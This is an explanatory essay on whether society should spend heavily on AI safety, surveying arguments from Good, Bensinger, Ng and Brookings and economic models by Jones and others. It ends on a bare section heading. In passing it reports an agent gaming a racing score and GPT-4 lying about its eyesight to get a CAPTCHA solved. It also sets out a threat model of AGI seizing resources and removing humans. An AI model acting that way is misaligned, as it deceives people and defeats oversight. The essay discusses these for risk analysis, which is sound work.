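# Should society spend heavily and urgently once AI surpasses humans at science and engineering?

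## The argument for urgent investment and the argument against it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do some of the work of scientists and engineers, such as writing software, solving hard mathematics problems and predicting how proteins fit together. The companies that build the strongest systems are trying to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI). *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, published by 80,000 Hours, defines AGI as AI that can compete with people at almost all mental tasks, or at least at the most economically valuable ones, including scientific research. Some researchers fear an AI catastrophe, meaning harm that kills a large share of humanity or permanently removes human control. Some of them want society to respond with the urgency and spending of a major war. Their opponents reply that the danger is too uncertain, too distant or too hard to reduce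 with money to justify such a response.

The case for spending heavily rests on five premises:

1. AI will surpass human scientists and engineers, or has already done so.
2. Science and engineering are the source of most of the power to change the world.
3. Such power in machines carries a serious risk of catastrophe.
4. Money can reduce that risk.
5. The work takes years, so it must start before the danger is plain.

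If all five premises hold, society should fund AI safety research now, which is work on getting AI systems to do what people intend, testing them, and limiting the harm they can cause. It should also fund resilience, such as better defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases. The premises don't settle how much to spend, because a premise can be barely true or true by a wide margin. For example, people call a risk of extinction "serious" whether it is one in a thousand or one in three.

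80,000 Hours, a non-profit organisation that advises people on careers, makes a similar argument. It argues that AI could replace human labour in the most valuable fields and that this could transform society as farming and the steam engine did. The change could come very fast, above all through recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, which speeds it up further. It also argues that the change would bring dangers up to and including extinction, and that work on those dangers is "tractable but neglected". As evidence of neglect, it estimates that a few thousand people work on the most important risks from AGI, roughly as many as work for one conservation charity, the Nature Conservancy. That is a good reason for one more person to join the field but a weaker reason for a vast state budget, since the advantage of working on a neglected problem shrinks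 as funding grows.

### Where the argument came from

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who worked at Bletchley Park with Alan Turing, had stated most of the first three premises by 1959. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), he imagined a machine good enough to design a better machine, after which people would hand over all the problems of science and technology. He thought the result would be either Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so it was important to give them the aim of serving human beings.

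Good's better-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though most later writers date it to 1965), supplied the terms for the idea. It defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good called it the last invention people need ever make, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. His paper is as much a source for people who want to build faster as for people who want to pay for safety. It opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", a sentence that popular retellings almost always drop, as James Barrat complained in Gizmodo.

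The premise about timing comes from a separate source, Wiener (1960), who warned that people's criticism of a machine's actions may come too late because people act more slowly than the machine. His example was a driver who sees and recognises a wall but reacts too late to avoid hitting it. He concluded that human understanding of machines should develop in step with their performance.

In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, focused on "STEM-level AGI", a system able to reason about all the hard sciences (STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics). When he called intelligence powerful, he largely meant that science is powerful, and that having all the sciences at once is worth more than the sum of them because an insight in one field leads to others in neighbouring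 fields.

Bensinger's argument for danger starts with plans for reaching a very hard goal, such as a fast computer emulation of a human brain. Such a plan is more likely to work if it also involves gathering resources and removing threats. Human bodies, food and air are resources, and humans are a threat because they might build a rival AI. So if somebody picked a plan at random from all those that would succeed, Bensinger expects that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone, even without malice. He adds that current training methods produce something closer to such a random plan than to what a well-meaning human would draw up. Much of the disagreement is about this last claim, because an opponent can accept the claim about random plans and deny that trained systems resemble them.

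Bensinger (2023), in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, described "a dire situation calling for an extraordinary response" and said that the response had to come before the harm. His urgent priority was a way to stop, either before anyone builds STEM-level AGI or before the technology spreads. In *AGI ruin mostly rests on strong claims about alignment and deployment*, Bensinger (2023) added that humanity does not reliably match its efforts to the importance and difficulty of a problem, and that a sane world would start too early and leave itself a margin. In a comment on that post, he denied meaning that more resources are useless, writing that ruin was almost certain, "but not if humanity gets its act together in a massive way". His call for mobilisation could support a case for wartime levels of spending, but he did not propose a budget.

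In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement urging the whole world to make it a priority to reduce the danger that AI will wipe out humanity, as it should with nuclear war and pandemics. According to 80,000 Hours, more than 1,000 AI scientists and industry leaders signed it, including the researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the company heads Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis. The statement's brevity helped it gather signatures but limits what it proves, because one signatory could want a billion dollars for research, another a treaty, and a third only a committee.

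None of these texts argues at any length that money reduces the risk. Those who argue for investment have taken their account of the danger from people who mostly wanted something other than investment.

### Three meanings of "surpass"

An AI system can surpass human scientists by producing a single result that no person had reached, such as a new proof. It can beat experts at set tasks, where someone else has chosen the question, supplied the materials and decided how to mark the answers. Or it can carry out whole research projects better than the best people, which includes choosing which questions are worth asking and noticing that the first idea was wrong.

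Most of the evidence listed in the 80,000 Hours guide concerns set tasks. Since early 2025, many models have outscored human experts on GPQA, a test of PhD-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology, and AI systems have beaten people at AI research tasks with a two-hour limit. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that AI still cannot reliably do most work that takes days or longer. Researchers track this gap with a time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a system can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, measured by how long the tasks take skilled humans.

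Bensinger's argument depends on AI that can carry out whole scientific projects. A reader of *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* asked whether "par-human" reasoning meant the level of all humanity, a median person or a genius. Bensinger answered that he meant matching smart humans across all the scientific work in a given field. A machine that could pass every chemistry exam but not run a laboratory programme would not meet that standard.

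Some dangers don't require an AI that can choose its own research questions. 80,000 Hours points out that an AI could contribute to a catastrophe just by helping a user design a pathogen. Evidence about how well AI does set tasks can therefore support spending on biological and cyber defence well before it supports fears of an AI takeover.

### Which premise each opponent denies

Andrew Ng, who helped start the research group Google Brain and later led research at the Chinese company Baidu, gave the opposition its best-known line: "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars" (quoted in Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*). In a 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said that he saw no "realistic path" from the AI of the day to a machine that wipes out humanity. Ng allowed that robots might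 one day be intelligent enough to worry about, just as Mars might one day fill up, but he denied that the work had to start yet.

The Washington research institute Brookings, in *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), cites Ng's comparison and bases a policy on it. It argues that existential risk, meaning extinction or a permanent loss of human control, is not "the pressing problem alarmists think it is", but "must eventually be faced and mitigated" if companies want to build generally intelligent systems. Brookings accepts that alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want, is unsolved. Its examples include a program that learned to collect points in a computer race by driving in circles instead of finishing, and GPT-4, which pretended to have poor eyesight so that a hired worker would pass a test meant to keep software out. It also accepts that a superintelligent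 machine with a badly specified goal could be lethal. But because AI still seemed far from general intelligence, Brookings recommends that researchers and governments give most of their effort to more urgent AI harms and rely on ordinary alignment work for clues about existential risk that could help later.

Some of the evidence behind that judgment is out of date. Brookings wrote in July 2025, after GPT-4.5 had disappointed, that there was "not a shred of evidence" of AI agents close to doing AI research at the level of a human technician. The two-hour research tests were already hard to reconcile with that claim, though AI's weakness on longer work is consistent with it. Brookings also relied on a survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce general intelligence. But the question covered only current approaches, and companies change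 their approaches. Ng has also raised the capability objection. The Hans India reported in *Andrew Ng* that he said in a talk that AGI "has been overhyped" and that people will long be able to do many things AI cannot.

Even if the capability estimate were right, it would not quite follow that there is "plenty of time". 80,000 Hours gives three reasons to start early even if AGI may be decades off: nobody knows the date, some of the technical and political problems could take many years to solve, and people need time to become expert. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI go further. In *Are you suggesting that ChatGPT could kill us all?*, they say they do not know when smarter-than-human AI will arrive, but still find far more evidence of danger than they need to justify "an aggressive international response today". *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, on their book's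 website, adds that without a quick mobilisation the world may get no chance to respond at all. Waiting is safe only if visible signs of danger appear early enough for people to respond, and Brookings does not show that they will.

Other opponents grant that AI will surpass humans at science and engineering but expect the effects to be slow. Research has bottlenecks, such as experiments, computing power or regulatory approval, that limit progress however much thinking is available. 80,000 Hours raises this objection to its own argument. Energy, chips and good data could hold back each new generation of AI, people could keep doing physical work and work that takes months for a long time, and the easy discoveries could run out. Bensinger expects a jump instead. He points to the board game Go, where AI went from losing to the weakest professionals to beating the best in about a year. He admits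 the example is not representative and adds others, such as humans' tiny working memory and the ease of giving software more computing power. These are all reasons to expect faster thinking. The Go analogy doesn't answer the objection about bottlenecks, because a program can play itself millions of times but nobody can run a clinical trial that way. 80,000 Hours argues more modestly that even a 10% chance of a fast transformation is worth preparing for. That seems right, though it supports preparation in general and not any particular sum.

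By September 2026 Ng was disputing the risk itself. NDTV's *Much More Science Fiction Than Science* reported that he called fears of extinction "much more science fiction than science" while accepting that AI brings dangers in cybersecurity. In New Delhi he compared AI with aviation, according to NDTV Profit's *A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make* (2026). He said that nobody controls an aeroplane perfectly, but engineers make flying safe by repeatedly finding and fixing faults. The comparison holds if people can learn from every failure. Bensinger thinks they may not be able to learn from the most important one, and he describes worrying only about dangers that experiments have already proved as a "lethal sort of methodology".

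Ng also argues from motive, saying that companies gain publicity, investors and helpful regulation when they describe their products as terrifying. This may well be true of some companies, and it is a reason to discount what they say, but it is little evidence about how dangerous the machines are. The essay *ASI existential risk* calls explanations from self-interest "too glib" on either side, since worrying about extinction has cost many people a lot of money.

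*The bullseye framework* gives a more technical version of the small-risk view. It argues that developers remove the flaws that hurt an AI at its own job and leave the rest, so an AI can be brilliant in its field and hopeless outside it, much as Bobby Fischer was a brilliant chess player and a wild conspiracy theorist. On this view, conquering a planet is outside the field of any AI that people mean to build. The difficulty, which the essay also discusses, is that people want AI to be good at strategy, persuasion and controlling physical systems, and a takeover would draw on those same skills.

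Some of the people most frightened of AI are the least sure that a large budget would help. In his MIRI essay, Bensinger writes that a safe civilisation would need several abilities, such as checking what a powerful AI is really aiming at, that researchers would have no obvious way to develop even with unlimited time on any concrete line of work he can name. *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* concludes that the field is so unprepared that it needs a long pause in the training of large models to gain time. Jerome Glenn, a futurist who heads a panel on AGI for the UN Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, wants work on international agreements to begin at once and asks for an investment of more than money (Glenn 2026, *Work must begin today on forging international agreements*). If these writers are right, a huge research budget can achieve little even if the first three premises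 are true, at least until somebody finds a direction worth funding.

The remaining opponents would spend the money on other harms first. Brookings points to limited resources, and Ng, answering the 2023 statement, listed bias, inaccurate output, lost jobs and concentrated power, according to Capital's *Andrew Ng, co-fondator Google Brain*, a Romanian news report. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher in Montreal, argues in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) that all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct. It is hard to dispute that extinction is the worst outcome, but that does not justify spending another dollar on preventing it unless the dollar makes it less likely. The two causes also compete less than the argument suggests, because research into why models behave as they do helps against discrimination today as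 well as loss of control later, as 80,000 Hours notes.

### Safety, speed and a war footing

Spending on AI can also make it less safe. Some people want the state to fund faster development of stronger AI, usually to beat another country to it. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the Marine Corps University website, calls for a "war philosophy" with which the "Free World" would win the race to AGI. It uses much the same language of emergency as safety advocates, but would fund the development they fear. A slogan such as "a Manhattan Project for AI" could describe either proposal, so readers have to check what the project would build.

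A war footing is a state response like that of a major war, combining a noticeable share of national income, emergency powers, and the direction of industry and talent to one goal. These have tended to come together in the past, but a government could adopt some without the others. It could spend very large sums on safety through ordinary grants and contracts, with no power to seize a data centre or conscript an engineer. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, accepts safety work but rejects compulsion. Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’* quotes him as saying that "safety is an engineering problem, not a legal one". He thinks that companies can move quickly and pause when a system is unsafe. Conversely, a ban on training larger models, the kind of measure suggested by Bensinger's wish for brakes, would need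 inspectors, treaties and strong legal powers, but perhaps no great research budget.

The other way to set the amount is proportional funding, which bases spending against a danger on its probability, the harm it would do, and how far spending reduces the risk. Governments already do this for smaller dangers. To value small reductions in the risk of death, the United States uses a value of a statistical life of about $10 million, so a measure that lowers each person's chance of dying by one in 100,000 is worth about $100 per person. Engineers can estimate from accident records how much a new road barrier reduces risk, but nobody has such records for AI catastrophe. This makes it hard to estimate the elasticity of risk to spending, which is the percentage by which a risk falls when spending against it rises by 1%. If the elasticity is 0.5, 10% more spending cuts the risk by about 5%, compared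 with about 0.5% if the elasticity is 0.05. Two people who held these different estimates but agreed on everything else, including a one in ten chance of catastrophe, would differ tenfold over what the next dollar is worth.

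## Economic models of how much to spend

Stanford economist Charles Jones made the best-known attempt to put a monetary value on the danger from AI. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) begins with the Covid-19 pandemic. The United States gave up about 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP) to limit Covid's mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think AI carries at least as large a risk over the next decade, so giving up a similar share of GDP might be reasonable.

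The comparison is only a rough guide. The pandemic was short, and Jones admits there is little reason to think that 4% was the right amount. In 2020 he and two colleagues calculated that Americans should be willing to give up 28% of GDP to avoid a disease with a mortality rate of 0.44%. The economist Judith Chevalier pointed out another difference in *Existential AI risk* (2025), a published comment on the paper. People who stayed at home during the pandemic mostly protected themselves, but a country that pays to prevent extinction also protects countries that pay nothing.

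The firmer argument uses the value of a statistical life. At $10 million a life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. That is more than a year's GDP per person, about $85,000, but the money protects all the remaining decades of a life, and people can spread the payments over the years before the danger arrives. Over 20 years it comes to $5,000 a year, about 6% of GDP, and over ten years to twice that. No known programme would remove the whole risk, so Jones built a model that also accounts for how effective the spending is.

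### Jones's model

In the model, one representative person has an income y and divides it between consumption, c, and spending on safety, x. At the end of the period a single danger arrives and kills everyone with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. The person picks the x that maximises

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y.

The term u(c) is the satisfaction from consuming now, V is the value of the life that follows if everyone survives, and β discounts that value a little because it lies in the future. At the best choice, the last dollar of safety spending adds as much expected value as the last dollar of consumption. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, this condition becomes

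s ÷ (1 − s) = elasticity of risk to spending × remaining risk × value of remaining life.

Jones measures the value of remaining life in years of consumption, dividing $10 million by average yearly consumption of $56,000 to get about 180. He multiplies this by an elasticity of only 0.01 and a risk of 1% to get 1.8%, which he offers as a cautious first estimate of the share of GDP worth spending.

For a fuller answer he has to say how risk falls with spending, and he chooses a curve on which each extra dollar does a little less than the one before:

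δ(x) = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × e^(−αNx).

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the fraction of that risk that spending can remove, N is the number of people who each spend x, and α sets how quickly risk falls as spending rises. Because α is hard to interpret on its own, Jones derives it from ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that would vanish if society spent a year's GDP on safety.

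The baseline case assumes a 1% risk, of which spending can remove at most half. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of that half, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75% (Jones, slides, August 2025). The baseline also assumes that the danger is ten years away and gives no weight to future generations. An extra dollar is worth a quarter as much to someone twice as rich, so each further cut in consumption hurts more than the last. Under these assumptions, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Changing one assumption at a time gives the following results.

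| Case | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Risk that remains, % | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67 | 0.275 |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3 | 0.39 | 0.207 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20 | 0.268 |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93 | 0.058 |
| Money can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8 | 0.39 | 0.701 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93 | 0.074 |
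| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78 | 0.207 |
| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9 | 0.78 | 0.209 |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62 | 0.277 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 | 0.56 | 0.234 |

The best amount is zero when even the first dollar of safety spending is worth less than a dollar of consumption. As an approximation, Jones multiplies ξ by the number of years and by the value of the lives that money could save, measured in years of GDP. If the product is below one, society should spend nothing. In the baseline it is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. It would fall below one if the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, or if spending were a fifth as effective.

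Because nobody knows the true ones, Jones also ran the model ten million times with random values. The risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the fraction of it that could be removed from none to all, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. Average spending was 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. When he let the risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

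### A problem with the units

These shares are too high for the paper's own inputs. At $10 million a life, removing a 1% risk is worth $100,000 per person, and removing a third of it is worth about $33,000. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years removes only that third and costs about $134,000 per person.

The model appears to use inconsistent units. One unit of income means ten years of GDP in the calculation of how far spending lowers the risk, but when a life is valued at 180 units of consumption, one unit means a single year. A life therefore counts for ten times too much against the money spent to save it. If both calculations use years, the best amount to spend in the baseline drops to zero. Spending a year's GDP costs $85,000 per person and lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000. Even the first dollar, which does the most good, returns only about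 40 cents.

The random runs have the same defect because they use the same equations. Jones nevertheless presented the figures again in his August 2025 slides, and Gilson (2026) still gave the average as slightly more than 8% of GDP in an article for Stanford's Graduate School of Business.

Large spending can still be justified after this correction, but only if the risk is higher than the baseline assumes or the spending is more effective. With the rest of the baseline unchanged, spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4%. At a risk of 5%, the median answer to one question in a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the best amount is about 8% of GDP a year for ten years.

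The baseline also implies that the first $100 billion would lower the risk by only a little more than one chance in 100,000. Jones did not base this figure on any study of safety research, and a field that employs only a few thousand people may well have cheaper ways to reduce the risk.

### The general rule

A simpler calculation avoids the problem with units and shows what the answer depends on. Let x be the amount spent, p(x) the risk that remains, and L the loss if the catastrophe happens. Society wants to keep the total of spending and expected loss as low as possible:

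total cost = x + p(x) × L.

Another dollar is worth spending as long as it reduces the expected loss by more than a dollar. The best amount is therefore the point where −p′(x) × L = 1, with p′(x) standing for the change in risk per extra dollar. Multiply both sides by x, write the elasticity as ε = −p′(x) × x ÷ p(x), and the result is

x = ε × p(x) × L.

The best amount to spend equals the elasticity of risk with respect to spending, multiplied by the remaining risk and the value of the loss. Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York derived the same relation from Jones's model in his *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* (2025). He put two question marks over the step that assigns the elasticity a value.

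In the United States, for example, valuing about 340 million lives at $10 million each gives a total of $3,400 trillion. A 1% risk of losing them all is an expected loss of $34 trillion, or $1.7 trillion a year if the risk is spread over 20 years. With an elasticity of 0.1, the rule justifies spending about $170 billion a year, a little over half a percent of GDP. If the risk is 0.01%, the justified spending falls to about $1.7 billion a year. For comparison, Lashkari estimates that the United States spends between 0.6% and 1.2% of GDP against climate change.

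The rule can also be used to judge Jones's more modest proposals. In his slides he called $100 billion a year, a third of 1% of GDP, "straightforward to justify". If the risk is 1% over 20 years, the elasticity must be about 0.06 to justify that sum. He told Gilson that the right figure was at least 1% of GDP, more than $310 billion a year, which would require an elasticity of about 0.18. Neither elasticity is absurd, but one of 0.01 would justify only $17 billion a year.

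The elasticity can also change as spending grows, so the rule needs the elasticity at the best level of spending, which may differ from today's. On Jones's curve, the elasticity is close to zero when spending is close to zero, because a 1% increase in a tiny budget buys almost nothing. Someone who measured it today and used it in the rule would conclude that the tiny budget was about right. When a field is very small, it is better to estimate how much risk the next billion dollars would remove.

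### Comparing AI safety with the military

The rule helps test a popular argument that compares budgets. In *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, an open letter to policymakers, Lee compares an American military budget of $800 billion with roughly $0.1 billion for AI alignment. Lee argues that a government that spends 8,000 times less on alignment must believe that the risk from AI is 8,000 times smaller. Lee assumes that the military risk to a country like the United States is at most an 8% chance, by 2100, of a catastrophe that kills one person in ten. Dividing that by 8,000 gives an implied AI risk of 0.001%, while the forecasters and experts Lee cites gave medians between about 2% and 12%.

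Lee argues that an official would have to be extremely confident to believe the lower number. Suppose she thinks there is a 0.05% chance that further study would lead her to agree with the experts that the risk is at least 2%. Then her estimate today must be at least 0.05% of 2%, which is 0.001%. To believe the risk is lower than that, she has to be more than 99.95% sure that further study would not persuade her. This is correct as a point about probability, and few officials could honestly claim such certainty.

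But the official could accept a much higher risk and still defend the budget. Under the rule, the ideal budgets for two risks are proportional to the risks only if the losses are equally large and both kinds of spending reduce risk equally well. A commenter on the letter called its opening step a non sequitur for this reason. Lee now states the assumption in a footnote and argues that it is reasonable.

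A military risk of 8% is only 1.6 times an AI risk of 5%, but military spending is 8,000 times spending on AI safety. To justify that gap, the elasticity for military spending would have to be 5,000 times the elasticity for AI safety, instead of equal to it as assumed. If 10% more military spending cut the military risk by 5%, then 10% more spending on alignment would have to cut the AI risk by only a thousandth of a percent. That is hard to believe if both budgets are near their ideal size. The letter is therefore wrong about what officials must think of the danger but probably right that alignment gets too little. It doesn't follow that alignment should get anything like $800 billion, since armies do more than prevent catastrophes and the military budget may itself be the wrong size.

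Another commenter said it was "not clear to me how to buy AI safety" and asked what the money would be spent on. Lee admitted not knowing, but described a hypothetical country that learns its enemies have built swarms of drones that can cheaply destroy its tanks and aircraft carriers. Its experts disagree about every possible defence, and every defence they test fails. Lee thinks the country would keep its military budget about the same and explore all the possibilities, and that cutting the budget a hundredfold would be mad. The commenter replied that only concrete plans turn into a budget.

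Lee also argues from expected value. If money spent on AI risk has a 50% chance of working as well as money spent on military risk, and otherwise does nothing, then on average it works half as well. That changes the ideal budget by a factor of two, far less than 8,000. The reasoning is sound, but it depends on the 50%. Someone who thinks there is only a one in a thousand chance that spending on this scale would be useful will get a very different answer. The drone story supports research more than a huge total. A sensible army would test lasers, nets and jammers before ordering thousands of any of them, because the tests would cost much less than the order.

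### The case without future generations

Some advocates of spending point to the trillions of people who might live if humanity survives. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments don't need that premise and shouldn't use it. Many voters reject it. It would also justify cutting pensions, medical care and parks for a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction, if the loss of all future generations outweighs everything else, and no democracy would keep such a policy for long. Shulman and Thornley instead use the same cost-benefit analysis that American agencies apply to road safety.

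They consider any catastrophe that kills at least five billion people, whether through nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or AI. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates the risks from these three dangers at 5%, 3% and 10% over a century, which they combine into a total of about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade. On these figures, an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

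Shulman and Thornley list measures that they expect to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to reduce the risk in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. A 0.1-point reduction would save 181,500 American lives on average. They value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, which gives $1.27 trillion. They then assume the whole benefit arrives at the end of the decade and discount it by 7% a year, the highest rate in official use, which leaves $646 billion. About $517 billion of this goes to Americans already alive. With values they find more realistic, including a 0.5-point reduction, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

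This argument is careful, but it supports a smaller AI budget than its headline suggests. The itemised costs add up to about $320 billion, of which AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion over the decade. Nearly all the rest would pay for defences against disease, such as vaccines, protective equipment and a network to detect new pathogens in waste water. These defences can also be justified without guessing about unprecedented events. Covid cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred roughly once a century. If the measures lowered the yearly chance of such a pandemic from 1% to 0.8%, they would be worth $32 billion a year, more than they are likely to cost.

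The case for spending the $10 billion on AI depends on a judgement about AI, but at the same conservative prices, it would pay for itself if it cut the risk of a global catastrophe by only about one in 65,000. To pay for itself, spending $170 billion a year for ten years would have to cut the risk by 170 times as much.

### Invented probabilities

Critics object that the numbers in all these calculations are made up. Lashkari lists several ways surveys about AI risk can mislead, including the wording of the questions and people's habit of overrating dangers that come easily to mind. He also quotes critics who say that people already worried about extinction funded and phrased the best-known survey. Chevalier thinks the subjective probabilities are a political problem too, because voters cannot tell whether their government is spending enough against a danger whose size nobody can check.

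Shulman and Thornley reply that the estimates needn't be accurate, because it is often enough for the risk to exceed some low value. This reply works well for cheap measures but badly for expensive ones. In the illustration above, a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.01% and a worrier who puts it at 1% can both support spending $1 billion a year on safety, but only the worrier can support $100 billion. Lashkari himself praises Jones for trying, and tells economists not to abandon important problems for lack of data.

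Running a model millions of times doesn't remove the difficulty, because somebody still has to choose the range. Jones drew the risk evenly between 0% and 2%, so only one run in 20 had a risk below 0.1%. Someone who thinks 0.01% is as plausible as 1% would draw the numbers differently and find many more cases in which the best amount to spend is zero. The 8.1% figure is the average of what society would spend if it knew the true values in each run. A government has to choose one budget without knowing them, so its best choice may not be 8.1%.

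Another way to react to unknown probabilities is to prepare for the worst one that seems plausible, which economists call ambiguity aversion. Lashkari says Jones's model leaves this out. It would usually increase spending, but an official who was equally cautious about how effective the money is would assume it achieves little and spend less.

Chevalier looks at how much governments already pay to prevent extinction by asteroid, rather than at surveys. She estimates that American efforts have cost at most $3 billion and have halved an annual risk of about 2.4 in a million. Over ten years this saves about 4,000 American lives on average, at roughly $0.75 million each, a tenth of the $7.5 million she takes as Jones's benchmark. European spending per person is about half the American level, and other countries spend almost nothing. Yet asteroid defence seems popular, since only 9% of Americans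 in a 2023 survey thought NASA should not do it.

Chevalier's figures show that governments do not spend on extinction risks what the value of a statistical life suggests they should. This may be a mistake, and she calls Jones's basic conclusion, that society should invest significantly, seemingly "incontrovertible". The asteroid record is more troubling as a guide to how governments will act. If each country counts only its own citizens, each will spend too little and hope that the others pay. The temptation is stronger with AI because holding back also means giving up profits.

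### What the money would buy

A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (an OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten) asked how much a dollar reduces the risk and suspected that the post's argument left this number out. The commenter added that many people who work on AI risk accuse one another of making it worse. If some safety work does increase the risk, the right budget for that work is zero.

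A critic of the Belief-Consistency Letter raised a similar worry, that new money would mostly speed up AI. Lee replied that alignment received between $0.1 billion and $0.2 billion, while the development of stronger AI received at least $200 billion. If the letter brought each of them another $1 billion, alignment funding would grow at least fivefold and development funding by at most half a percent. This is a good answer if money meant for one purpose ends up funding the other, but a weaker one if safety research produces a discovery useful for building stronger AI, because a discovery's effect has little to do with its cost.

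Jones also models safety and development as separate decisions. Lashkari doubts that they are, since most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how companies develop AI. A rule requiring six months of testing before release adds little to a company's safety budget but may cost it a lot in lost business. Spending figures can therefore leave out much of the cost of safety and much of the most effective action.

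The shortage of able researchers is a more practical limit. If only a few thousand people work on the most serious risks, as 80,000 Hours estimates, then $170 billion a year comes to tens of millions of dollars each. In the first year, much of that would raise salaries or go to people who know little about the subject. Over ten years, it could train new researchers and draw in good ones from other fields. The elasticity is therefore likely to be low for a sudden increase in spending and higher for one that people expect. Computing power might replace some of the missing researchers if AI systems can do useful safety research themselves.

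Lee argues that money determines how many clever people work on a problem, and suggests ways to spend it that don't need many alignment researchers. Companies could protect their networks better against hackers, and could adopt promising safety methods that are currently too expensive. The government could also keep a reserve in case AI had to be shut down in an emergency, to compensate people who lost their jobs and buy out businesses that depended on AI. That reserve might be very large, but it would cost little until it was needed.

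### Waiting

These unknowns suggest a reason to wait, since in a few years people will know more about how dangerous AI is and which safety methods work, and money spent before then may be wasted. Jones's model leaves this out because the person in it chooses once and learns nothing afterwards. Lashkari sketches a version in which society chooses again in each period, as evidence about the danger comes in. He cites the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who found that it can be best to delay adopting a technology whose harms are irreversible.

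Their result supports waiting to use AI, which is different from waiting to spend on safety. A society can adopt a dangerous technology later, but if it postpones safety research while companies keep building, the danger may arrive before the research is done.

Delaying AI also means forgoing the economic growth it could bring. Jones's earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), weighs that loss against the risk of extinction. It assumes that AI raises growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Whether to use the AI, and for how long, depends on how quickly the satisfaction from extra consumption diminishes. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption, so that each doubling adds the same amount, it is best to run the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer at a one in three risk of extinction. If satisfaction levels off a little faster, the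 best period is 4.5 years, and the acceptable risk of extinction falls to 4%. If the annual risk is 2%, it is best not to start. Jones calls the risk figures "completely made up", and the exercise is meant to show how sharply the answer depends on them.

Longer lives change the result more than wealth does. In a second version of the model, AI poses a one-time risk of human extinction. People who fairly soon get little from extra wealth would accept a risk of only 2% to 5% in return for fast growth. If AI also halved the death rate, they would accept 25% to 30%, because the model counts dying of cancer and dying in an AI catastrophe equally. Jones notes that many people would not count them equally, since only the catastrophe would end humanity. But this version explains why someone can take the danger seriously and still oppose a long delay.

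An extension of this model on the Effective Altruism Forum, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, examines a six-month pause for safety work. The pause lowers the yearly existential risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9% but delays growth of 30% a year. In most cases, it makes people worse off. It helps only when the benefit of extra wealth falls slowly as people get richer and they also either care a good deal about the distant future or get the larger cut in risk. The post also estimates the ideal length of a pause, but a correction in August 2025 reported an error in that code and found that some pauses were worthwhile after all.

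Safety spending doesn't have to slow growth, so delaying it saves only the money itself. The harm from delay depends on when the danger comes. If the risk is spread evenly over 20 years, a two-year delay leaves people unprotected against a tenth of it. If nearly all of the risk comes at the end, the same delay adds almost no risk, unless the research needs most of the 20 years. Jones's model can't be used to settle this, because it assumes that a dollar spent the day before the danger arrives works as well as one spent ten years earlier. In practice, earlier spending can matter more, because one experiment often has to finish before anyone can design the next.

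Waiting may show how capable AI has become, but it won't show which safety methods work unless somebody tests them. A government that is unsure of the elasticity could start with a budget of a few billion dollars, chosen partly for what the government would learn from it, and multiply it if the early work reduced the risk. Under the rule, $1.7 billion a year is justified even at a risk of 0.01% and an elasticity of 0.1, so a fairly sceptical government could still justify spending about that much to start.

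## Models of how automated research would change the pace of technology

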